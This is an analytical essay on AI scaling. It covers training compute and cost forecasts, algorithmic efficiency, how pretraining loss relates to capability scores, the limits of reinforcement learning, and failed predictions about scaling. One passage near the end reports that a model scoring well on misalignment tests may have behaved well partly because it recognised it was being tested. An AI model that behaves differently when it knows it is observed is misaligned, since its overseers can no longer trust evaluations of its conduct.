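In 2024 Epoch AI forecast that training runs of about 2×10^29 FLOP, ten thousand times the size of GPT-4's, would be feasible by 2030. The chip figures reported for GPT-4 work out to roughly 19 million H100-hours. The table scales this figure up for 100-day runs, assuming each chip draws 700 watts and costs $2 an hour to rent.

| Training run | H100 chips | Power for the chips | Rental cost |
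|---|---|---|---|
| 2×10^25 FLOP (GPT-4) | 8,000 | 6 megawatts | $38 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 40,000 | 28 megawatts | $190 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 400,000 | 280 megawatts | $1.9 billion |
| 10^28 FLOP | 4 million | 2.8 gigawatts | $19 billion |
| 2×10^29 FLOP | 79 million | 55 gigawatts | $380 billion |

A more realistic version of the last run would take 300 days and use chips that did four times as much work per watt. That would bring the power below 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors, before adding cooling and networking.

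Paying for a run of 2×10^29 FLOP looks difficult but not impossible. If the largest run of 2026 used about 10^27 FLOP, fourfold annual growth would reach that size in a little under four years. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply to Ord, estimates that hardware improves about 1.4-fold a year. If all of that improvement went into lowering the price of computing, the $380 billion cost would fall to about $105 billion over the same period. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, the largest stock market launch in history according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A laboratory would also have to pay for experiments, staff and the chips that serve its customers.

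Text would probably run short before either. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2×10^29 FLOP needs about 820 trillion tokens, twice the effective stock that Villalobos and colleagues estimated. A developer could still use the compute for a larger model, repeated or synthetic text, or RL, but the simple formula would no longer describe the result.

Events so far fit Epoch AI's forecast only if the guess about Mythos is right. METR's study of Anthropic reported no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further, but thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

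### The same loss for less compute

Better training methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss. If a new method needs only a third of the compute, researchers call that a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency and say that the developer's "effective compute" has tripled. Ord cites an Epoch AI estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold a year. Combined with fourfold growth in actual compute, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, which cuts the time needed to halve the reducible loss from 3.3 years to 1.8.

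*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* uses this to argue that progress would continue even if AI investment stopped growing as a share of the economy. Annual gains of threefold from algorithms and 1.4-fold from hardware would still multiply effective compute by ten every 1.6 years. Ord's essay had already countered that a better algorithm lowers the constant in the cost formula but leaves the exponent unchanged, so each further step still multiplies the cost by the same factor. Both points seem right, but the first measures progress per year and the second measures it per dollar.

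The threefold figure is less solid than it looks, because the same improvement can be worth very different amounts at different scales. Chinchilla's advice to use more text is a good example. Suppose a developer trains every model on 300 billion tokens, as the makers of GPT-3 and Gopher roughly did, and then switches to 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants give these savings:

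| Model trained on 300 billion tokens | Compute used | Compute for the same loss after switching | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 billion parameters | 5.0×10^22 | 4.3×10^22 | 1.2 times |
| 280 billion (Gopher) | 5.0×10^23 | 1.5×10^23 | 3.4 times |
| 2.8 trillion | 5.0×10^24 | 2.9×10^23 | 18 times |

Tests on small models would show that the change is a minor improvement, while extrapolating to huge models would suggest a very large one. A yearly rate calculated from a series of such discoveries therefore depends on the size of the model and on how badly developers would otherwise have trained it. A small laboratory may also gain much less from published methods than the headline rate implies.

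Estimates of how fast compute requirements fall also differ in what they hold fixed. Some track the compute needed to reach a given loss, and others the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score. Benchmark-based estimates tend to show faster declines because a newer model can match an old score through reasoning training, practice on similar questions or training on a larger model's output, none of which has to lower its pretraining loss. These gains still save buyers money, but they are weaker evidence that pretraining itself has become more efficient.

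McCandlish attributes many of the recent gains to algorithms, and expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research, even without much larger training runs. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by thezvi, likewise thought better compute efficiency was a very large part of the recent acceleration, but neither gives a rate.

### When smaller models beat larger ones

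Sara Hooker, who led a research laboratory at Cohere before founding Adaption Labs, draws a stronger conclusion in an early 2026 interview with The Indian Express, *Making models bigger won’t get us far, AI must adapt like humans*. She says that scaling laws are broken and that "just making the model bigger is done", because she thinks scaling the Transformer further won't bring worthwhile gains. She argues that RL and extra computation when answering cost far less and return more per unit of compute, so ingenuity matters more than owning the most chips.

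Small models provide some evidence that existing abilities get cheaper. Chinchilla beat Gopher with a quarter of the parameters. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) describes a mid-sized model that performs close to the larger Opus 4.8. Anthropic's modest training runs are further evidence.

But these comparisons usually set a newer small model against an older large one, with different data and training methods. They show that size predicts ability poorly across generations. To show that size has stopped helping, someone would need to train a small and a large model with the same current methods and find no difference in ability. Small models may also owe some of their ability to large ones. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic used the unreleased Claude 3.5 Opus to write training text for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it sold. If so, Sonnet would have been worse without the larger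 model.

Hooker's claim about the Transformer looks weaker since OpenAI published its losses, because GPT-4.5's larger run lowered the loss. When the interviewer raised Amodei's view that pretraining still brings gains, she argued more narrowly that even if some gains remain, nobody would quadruple the size of their model in the next year. That is a prediction about spending, and it could be true even if the scaling law holds.

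### What a fixed ability costs to use

The cost of using a model depends on its size, so a threefold gain in training efficiency does not make it three times cheaper to run. If the developer shrinks the model and its training text in proportion, the number of parameters falls by a factor of the square root of three, or 42%. With hardware also improving 1.4-fold a year, the cost per token of running a model with a given loss would fall about 2.4-fold a year.

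Developers can reduce the compute needed to run a model by training a smaller one for longer than the Chinchilla rule advises. Based on the refitted constants, a model half Chinchilla's size would match its loss after about 3.6 trillion training tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. Training would take 30% more compute, but running the model afterwards would take half as much per token.

List prices are indirect evidence that existing abilities are getting cheaper. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens for its Sonnet models in 2024, and set the same price for the much more capable Sonnet 5 from September 2026, after a cheaper introductory period. Anthropic says Sonnet 5 uses tools at a level that required larger, more expensive models a few months earlier. This is the seller's own claim, and list prices depend on what customers will pay as well as on the cost of running the model.

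The cost of a completed task also depends on how many tokens the model writes, so it can rise even when the price per token falls. If the price per token falls by three quarters but a reasoning model writes ten times as much, the task costs two and a half times as much. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) therefore gives a more useful figure, an estimated 25% saving over Fable 5 on typical workloads. This is an average across customers' work, so some tasks will have become much cheaper and others not at all.

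For harder problems, the extra tokens can be most of the cost. Ord reproduces OpenAI's chart of how o1, its first reasoning model, scored on a competition for strong secondary-school mathematicians. Each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute used to answer by roughly the same factor. Reports of collapsing prices and growing bills can both be right, because a question that GPT-4 could answer in 2023 now costs little, while a customer who always wants the best available answer to a hard problem may pay more each year.

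## How much of a model's ability comes from pretraining?

Lowering pretraining loss is only one way to improve what a finished model can do, which is what customers pay for. In late 2026, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic looked at much the same loss figures but emphasised different things. Pachocki treats pretraining as the source of a model's abilities, which later training mostly brings out. Kaplan stresses how much ability reinforcement learning (RL) can add without changing the pretraining loss.

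### Abilities that appeared as loss fell

In his post for OpenAI, Pachocki matches models' abilities to their loss on the company's code. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of chain-of-thought reasoning, which means writing out intermediate steps before answering. He reports "transformative capabilities" in mathematics and cybersecurity at losses below 0.8. He adds that GPT-2 was arguably the first model to write coherent paragraphs consistently, and that GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt.

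Pachocki acknowledges that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these values. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, went further and said that nobody on Earth had predicted which ability would appear at which value. The thresholds were therefore described only after the abilities had appeared. Pachocki says he doesn't know what the next abilities will be either, and that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

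The list also mixes the effects of pretraining with those of everything that came after it. OpenAI post-trained all the recent models on the list, using better methods each year, so a model with a loss of 0.76 differs from GPT-4 in much more than its loss. Only a few models have a loss below 0.8, and all of them came after two years of heavy investment in RL.

The history of chain-of-thought is better evidence for Pachocki's view. By 2023, pretraining had given GPT-4 a weak but useful ability to reason in steps. OpenAI noticed this and strengthened the ability with RL to make o1, whose base model had almost the same loss as GPT-4's.

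### Equal losses, different abilities

Kaplan compared the losses with overall ability scores from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both versions use item response theory, a method from educational testing. It assigns each benchmark a difficulty and each model an ability, choosing the values that best fit the models' scores. This lets researchers compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models connect their benchmarks.

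According to the notes page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version of the organisation's index (AECI) covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. The scores are close for the two models that are easy to check. Epoch AI's public score for o1 is 142.7, compared with 142.5 on AECI, and its score for o3 is 147.1, compared with 149.

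机器之心 reports the losses and scores from Kaplan's charts. The losses are comparable only within a company.

| Model | Company | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
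| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal, August 2026 | Anthropic | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal, September 2026 | Anthropic | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal, November 2026 | Anthropic | 0.225 | 186.3 |

From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. From GPT-4o to o3, the loss barely changed and the score rose by 22 points. RL and longer thinking thus raised the score about twice as much as the large pretraining run behind GPT-4.5. Some of o3's lead comes from using more compute on each question, since it writes far more before answering. Loss doesn't measure that kind of gain, because the model must predict the next token of existing text without thinking first.

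The Claude Sonnet series fits the same pattern, with scores rising 10.5 points while loss stayed the same. The pattern also extends beyond the early reasoning models. Fable 5.2 and the internal model from August 2026 differ by only 0.001 in loss but by 3.6 points in score.

Over the longer run, scores rise as loss falls, but the number of points gained for a given drop in loss varies. If GPT-4.5's rate of about 3.6 points per 0.01 had held, the fall in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have raised the score by about 50 points. The score rose by 27, including everything OpenAI gained from more than a year of further RL. According to 机器之心, Cotra and Denain noticed a similar mismatch, with OpenAI's loss falling faster since early 2026 but the ECI not speeding up to match.

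The mismatch has several possible causes. OpenAI may have improved its models' code prediction more than their general ability. The index may also have too few hard benchmarks to separate the best models, and Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in their public configurations but its own models in their best internal configurations. Whatever the cause, the mismatch counts against Pachocki's expectation that each further reduction in loss will bring a larger leap. He could fairly answer that an average over hundreds of benchmarks gives little weight to solving open problems in mathematics.

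Faisal quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A low loss means that ordinary post-training can draw on a good deal of ability, but it is a poor guide to how much more RL could add. The bound isn't strict, because a developer can make the loss look worse without making the finished model worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z would have an infinite loss, because it would give zero probability to tokens that do occur, but it could still be extremely capable. In Kaplan's more realistic examples, a developer could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, or train for something other than next-token prediction, and the model would be no worse once RL is finished.

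### Why scores are harder to forecast than loss

Part of the difficulty is arithmetic. Suppose a question has an exact answer 20 tokens long, and an answer with any mistake gets no credit. The probability that a model produces the whole answer is e^(−20ℓ), where ℓ is its average loss on those tokens.

| Loss on the answer's tokens | Typical probability per token | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
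| 0.22 | 80% | 1% |
| 0.11 | 90% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 36% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 82% |

The model improves steadily down the table, but scoring only whole answers shows almost no improvement and then a rapid rise. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), when many researchers believed that abilities appeared suddenly at a certain model size. More than 92% of the apparent jumps they found on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, occurred under two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice grade. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, it improved smoothly instead of in jumps.

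This explains much about Pachocki's thresholds. One false step invalidates a proof, so the rate at which a model solves open problems is a very strict score. With steady improvement, that rate could stay near zero for years and then jump within months. The jump still matters to mathematicians, who can't publish a nearly correct proof.

Even with this knowledge, the jump is hard to predict. A forecaster would need the loss on the tokens that decide the answer, but a laboratory's headline figure averages over all of its test text, most of which is indentation, variable names and other routine material. Multiple-choice scores add another complication because a model's choice also depends on how much probability it gives the wrong options, which its loss on the right answer doesn't measure.

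These problems help explain why only 39% of tasks scaled predictably in a meta-analysis by Lourie, Hu and Cho. On the other tasks, some scores got worse with scale, some rose and then fell, and some followed no visible trend.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang and colleagues (February 2026) estimate the best score that models reach at a given amount of pretraining compute, after whatever post-training their developers chose. Using thousands of results, they fitted an S-shaped curve near the top scores of older models and checked it against newer ones. On most tasks the curve hardly moved, so pretraining compute still set a fairly stable limit on what post-training could reach. The curve kept rising in mathematical reasoning, where RL should help most because a program can check the answers. Some of that rise could also come from test questions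 leaking into training data, a possibility the researchers examined.

### The index since reasoning models arrived

The public ECI gives a rough sense of how much RL has added across the industry. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Among non-reasoning models, the best score has risen by 6 points a year.

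The split between the 6 points and the other 8 doesn't cleanly separate the effect of pretraining from that of RL. Developers post-train their non-reasoning models too, sometimes on text that reasoning models wrote. They also have little reason to put their best base model into a product that can't reason, so 6 points a year may understate the gain from better pretraining alone.

The timing also only roughly matches the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration of about 90% to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model went on sale. METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete, began growing 40% faster around October. The two measures support each other less than they seem to, because both rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers, the kind that RL trains on.

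Anthropic's unreleased models suggest faster progress in 2026. Between August and November they gained 10.5 points on AECI, and their loss fell by 0.013. thezvi argues that these models undermine the milder reading of Anthropic's progress, in which there was a single jump at Mythos and little change in speed otherwise. Including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. The series is short, with three data points over three months, and because pretraining and post-training improved together, it doesn't show how much each contributed.

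### How well does RL scale?

If pretraining stalled, laboratories would put more compute into RL. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) studied how that pays off in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. They found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share of problems the model solves before RL, and A is the ceiling this share approaches with more RL. C is the compute used for RL, C_mid is the compute that brings half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, nine times C_mid brings 90% of the possible gain, and 99 times C_mid brings 99%.

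The curve was regular enough that researchers predicted the results of a single 100,000 GPU-hour run from its early part. Many popular adjustments to the training method changed only how quickly a model approached its performance ceiling, though some changed the ceiling.

In one study, the choice of base model affected the performance ceiling for reinforcement learning (RL). A larger model had a much higher ceiling than one with 8 billion parameters, and overtook the smaller model with about a sixth of the RL compute. This is some of the most direct evidence that pretraining and RL work together, because the researchers applied the same RL recipe to both models. But the comparison covers only two base models, which also differ in design, and the ceilings were fitted for one method and one set of problems. Harder problems or a better recipe could raise them.

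Toby Ord criticizes how slowly RL improves accuracy in the middle of the curve, before the ceiling matters. OpenAI published two charts of o1's accuracy, one against the compute used to answer and one against the compute used in RL. Both covered about a hundredfold range of compute. Ord measured the slopes and found that the RL line was half as steep. Using 100 times the compute to answer typically raises a model's accuracy from about 20% to 80% on such a test. At half the slope, the same gain from RL would take 10,000 times the compute.

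Even so, RL at first improved models for little extra compute, because laboratories started with so little RL. Suppose RL begins at 1% of pretraining compute. A tenfold increase, to 10%, raises total training compute by only 9%. The next tenfold increase makes RL as large as pretraining and raises the total by about 80%. A third multiplies the total by 5.5. If each tenfold increase brings a similar gain, the early ones give the most improvement per unit of added compute, and a laboratory that uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining has already made them.

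Ord's slopes come from one company's early reasoning model and one competition. Better methods since then have probably made RL more efficient, but those methods don't change the order of the steps that need little compute and the steps that need a lot.

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) traces RL's heavy use of compute to a more basic cause, the amount of information it supplies compared with pretraining. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so each token in pretraining can supply at most that much. Knowing how common each token is lowers this to about 11 bits, and a model that already predicts well has even less to learn. For Chinchilla, the reducible part of the loss was about 0.25 nats, or 0.36 bits, per token.

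In the simplest form of RL, a model may write 10,000 tokens and learn only whether its final answer was right, which is one bit at best. In pretraining, 10,000 tokens would offer Chinchilla about 3,600 bits of learnable structure. When the model nearly always fails, an attempt reveals even less:

| Success rate | Average information per attempt | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 2 |
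| 10% | 0.47 bits | 10 |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 1,000 |

Counting bits exaggerates RL's disadvantage because some bits are more valuable than others. Much of the information from pretraining concerns incidental details of how people write, while the single bit from RL indicates whether the model's whole approach to a problem worked. Some RL methods also score intermediate steps, which provides more information per attempt.

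The table does show why RL depends on pretraining. A network with random parameters and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10^50 attempts, so RL would have no success to reinforce. RL can start from random play in board games, because one side wins even when both play badly. Pretraining raises the success rate from practically zero to a level high enough for RL to learn from. Each improvement in the base model also reduces the compute RL needs on hard problems, because more attempts succeed.

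### Does RL add abilities the base model lacked?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests Pachocki's idea that RL draws out latent ability. It compares base models with the same models after RL, letting each try every problem many times. It uses pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. The RL models solved clearly more problems when k was 1, but as k grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then solved more.

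For example, suppose a base model solves one problem in 2% of its attempts and a harder one in 0.1%. After RL, it might solve the easier problem 70% of the time and never solve the harder one.

| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, easier problem | 2% | 99% |
| Base model, harder problem | 0.1% | 23% |
| RL model, easier problem | 70% | 100% |
| RL model, harder problem | 0% | 0% |
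| Base model, average | 1% | 61% |
| RL model, average | 35% | 50% |

RL has made models far more useful but has also narrowed what they can do. Yue and colleagues concluded that the RL methods they tested mostly made models better at finding solutions the base model could already reach. Training on a stronger model's reasoning, by contrast, could add new reasoning patterns.

Wen and colleagues (2025) replied in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k overstates base models' ability. With hundreds of attempts, a model can reach a correct number by luck despite faulty reasoning, especially when answers are short. When they required the reasoning to be correct as well, the models trained with RL kept their lead at large k.

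Researchers at NVIDIA objected that most academic RL runs are too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that its base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the base model was weak, which suggests that Yue and colleagues' result is partly due to testing mathematics and code, where the base models had already been trained on a lot of similar material.

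It is hard to tell where an ability came from in models trained on the open web, because nobody knows everything in their training data. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) trained models from scratch on artificial problems, so the researchers controlled what pretraining contained. RL extended what the models could do, even when they were allowed 128 attempts per problem, but only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the RL problems were difficult without being out of reach. The models could carry a skill into a new setting only if pretraining had included at least a little exposure to that setting.

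These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. RL can build new abilities by combining and extending what a model already does occasionally, but it fails when the model has nothing to extend. A short run on familiar problems will mostly sharpen existing skills, as Yue and colleagues found. None of these experiments comes close to the scale of RL at a leading lab, so they don't show how far a long series of small extensions could take a model.

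Sharpening is valuable in any case, because a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right.

### If pretraining stalled

OpenAI's products from 2024 to 2025 show roughly what happens when pretraining stops improving. Their base models' loss stayed almost flat while AECI scores rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, so RL and longer thinking can sustain progress for at least a year or so without better pretraining. But labs were starting from very little RL, so the first tenfold increases cost almost nothing. Further tenfold increases from today's level of spending would cost much more.

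Larsen and colleagues, who forecast AI progress at the AI Futures Project, are more optimistic about what RL could still do. They say it is unclear how much additional post-training depends on better base models, but they find it plausible that current ones are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher fairly efficiently. This is a judgement they have not tested experimentally. If they are right, a plateau in pretraining might not last, because such a system could look for better pretraining methods. The evidence from smaller models favours some caution, since a fixed base model seems to limit how much RL can improve it.

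RL can best substitute for further pretraining where a program can check the answer and the base model already succeeds sometimes, as in much of mathematics and programming. It helps far less with rare facts, which a model can only learn from text that contains them, and with tasks that have no checkable answers. If pretraining stalled, progress would therefore probably slow unevenly, with code and mathematics continuing to improve for some time after general knowledge levelled off.

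Better pretraining can also replace some of the work done in later stages. According to 机器之心, OpenAI has found that models can do more tasks without any chain of thought as their loss falls, so a stronger base model can immediately answer some questions that a weaker one would have to work through. This saves the compute that longer thinking would use each time someone asks such a question.

A stronger base model may also learn better from post-training. IT之家 reports scores from Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour (lower is better). Four recent models scored 3.19 (Haiku 5.5, the smallest), 3.10 (Sonnet 5.5), 2.79 (Opus 5.5) and 2.67 (Fable 5.2, which has the strongest base model). Kaplan takes this as preliminary evidence that better base models generalise more readily from alignment training. He also notes that Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may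 have behaved well partly because it recognised the test.

The question of what percentage of a model's ability comes from pretraining therefore has no good answer. RL on language needs a pretrained model to have anything to reinforce, and much of a base model's ability goes unused until RL is applied, as comparing GPT-4.5 with o3 shows. Which of the two gives the better return on compute also changes over time. RL did in 2024, and the falling losses of 2026 suggest that pretraining had become attractive again.

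The boundary between the stages is also blurring, and Pachocki says new algorithms can contribute to this. Kaplan expects that if labs agreed to limit pretraining loss, some would take smaller base models, train them with much more RL, and move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage.

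## Which abilities were expected to resist scaling, and did they?

Long before the laboratories published their losses, some researchers predicted that language models would lack particular abilities no matter how large they became. A few gave examples specific enough to check.

### Meaning from text alone

The linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn what the text means. They defined meaning as the link between words and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends. They imagined a clever octopus that taps the cable between two castaways and learns to predict their messages. It can pass for one of them in small talk. But when the other is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus cannot give a useful answer, because it has never connected the word "stick" to a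 stick, and seeing more messages would not change that.

They also tried GPT-2, which gave useless advice about the bear and completed "Three plus five equals" with answers that included seven, six, ten and five. They argued that this sum was beyond "any pure LM". That claim was already wrong when they presented the paper in July 2020. In May, OpenAI had reported that GPT-3 got every two-digit addition in its test right after seeing a few worked examples in the prompt. GPT-3 was a base model without RL or a calculator, so the improvement came from larger-scale pretraining.

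The general claim is harder to test. Bender and Koller said that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub could not work out what a program does when it runs. Current models can do this for many short programs. But GitHub also contains unit tests, which pair inputs with outputs, and Bender and Koller had already counted those as partial grounding. The leading models have also trained on images and on the results of running code, while the argument is about systems trained only on text.

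The board game Othello is a cleaner test. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves. They found a representation of the board inside it, and when they altered that representation, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. So a network can reconstruct something it has never observed, at least when the moves fully determine it. This does not refute Bender and Koller's definition, under which even accurate translation might not require understanding. Their predictions about what models would be able to do have fared badly, but test scores may not be able to settle their claim about meaning.

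### The object on the moved table

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a simpler example in 2022. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. He believed no text explains anything so obvious, so no language model would learn it, however large. By 2023, language models were answering such questions correctly without cameras or tools.

Pretraining probably deserves most of the credit here as well. LeCun may be right that hardly anyone writes this down about tables, but people write constantly about passengers on ships and cups on trays. A model that has learned the general pattern can apply it to a table. (His example also became famous, so later models may have read about it, but they can handle variations.)

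The table example was only a small part of LeCun's case. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*, he asks why a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours when millions of hours of simulated practice are not enough for a self-driving car. He answers that people start with background knowledge, which they acquire as babies, mostly by watching the world. He says the most intelligent systems of the time had less common sense than a house cat. In another episode, *Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, he adds that machines can't clear a dinner table and fill the dishwasher as any ten-year-old can. A model that answers a question about a table in words has not shown that it could do these physical tasks.

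### Marcus and the wall

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws measured word prediction instead of comprehension, and might not hold forever. He cited research on models larger than GPT-3 in which scaling had begun to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and suggested that deep learning might already be approaching diminishing returns. In one of his examples, GPT-3 was given a story about someone adding a teaspoon of grape juice to cranberry juice, and continued it with "drink it. You are now dead." As a remedy, he proposed combining neural networks with symbolic programs, which apply explicit rules.

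Marcus was wrong about the timing. GPT-4 came out a year later with a much lower loss than GPT-3.5, and reasoning became one of the fastest-improving abilities. He was closer to the truth in doubting that size alone would produce it. On the MATH benchmark, OpenAI reported 60% for GPT-4o and 95% for o1. The two have the same pretraining loss, and the improvement came from reinforcement learning and longer thinking.

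Marcus now stresses this narrower reading. He told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), he credits much of the recent improvement to symbolic tools, such as code interpreters and verification programs, and says this vindicates hybrid systems.

Results from the International Mathematical Olympiad support him only in part. In 2024, Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard with systems that wrote formal proofs for a program to check. A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold with models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language. These models did not need a symbolic proof checker during the exam, though programs that check answers had probably helped to train them.

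Optimists have made bad predictions too. Marcus's essay opens with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, telling a conference in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Six years later, Marcus wrote that deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist.

### What the forecasters expected

A few well-known sceptics may not be representative. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 with participants including AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records on other questions. In 2025 it compared their forecasts with what had happened. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the progress that occurred.

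| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21% | 9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7% |
| QuALITY (questions on long passages) | 44% | 20% |
| Olympiad gold medal by 2025 | 9% | 2% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts were closer. Four related questions are a small sample, since one unexpected advance could have made the forecasts wrong on all of them. However, there were at least two advances. Pretraining accounts for most of the surprise on MMLU, because GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023, before reasoning models existed. The surprises in mathematics are due much more to RL.

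### Two hard benchmarks

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The best models scored about 3% in May 2025 and above 90% in July 2026.

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, it reported that language models without reasoning training scored 0%. RL and longer thinking therefore look essential to the later gains, although base models also improved over the same period. Developers can also generate practice puzzles of the same type, so a high score is now weaker evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar problems than it was at launch. The successor, ARC-AGI-3, uses interactive games without instructions.

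FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

The first score is from the original 50 problems, and the second is from a corrected set of 43. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, released the corrected set in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of problems across all FrontierMath tiers. A model can't get credit for a correct solution if the official answer is wrong, so the errors may have lowered the early score, but they can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to score on, a model that scored 5% overall would have solved only about 9% of the rest.

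The cause of the improvement on FrontierMath is less clear, because pretraining loss, RL and tools all improved between the two dates and nobody has published a test that separates their effects.

### Why common skills come first

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues developed a formula based on the intuition that networks learn common patterns before rare ones. They assumed that prediction depends on many separate skills, each of which a network either has or lacks. One such skill might be continuing a numbered list.

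Rank the skills by how often they help, and suppose that the share of tokens on which skill number k helps is proportional to

1/k^(1+α)

If a network has learned the first n skills, the loss it could still remove comes from the remaining skills, whose shares add up to a total proportional to 1/n^α. This total follows a smooth power law even though the network learns each skill suddenly. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the network's size N, so this loss falls as 1/N^α, as in the Chinchilla formula.

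A network needs some minimum number of examples to learn a skill, so a skill that is ten times rarer takes ten times as much text. The rarer skill is also further down the ranking. With α = 0.34, Hoffmann and colleagues' value, the network would have to learn about 5.6 times as many skills to reach it, which would take 5.6 times as many parameters. Together, the extra text and parameters increase total compute 56-fold.

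Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial mixture of small puzzles. Networks learned each type of puzzle abruptly, while the average loss fell smoothly. In real language models, they found that loss on some tokens dropped suddenly as models grew, while loss on others fell gradually, perhaps because several skills helped predict them.

Later work supports the mechanism better than the details. *An Exactly Solvable Model for Emergence and Scaling Laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) predicted when a network would learn each skill using a single fitted constant, but again on artificial puzzles. A harder test is the simple model's implication that loss should fall with the amount of text, D, as 1/D^(α/(1+α)), which gives an exponent of 0.25 when α is 0.34. Hoffmann and colleagues' original fit gave a fairly close 0.28. Besiroglu and colleagues' refit gives about 0.37 for text and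 0.35 for size, but the simple model doesn't allow the text exponent to be larger than the size exponent.

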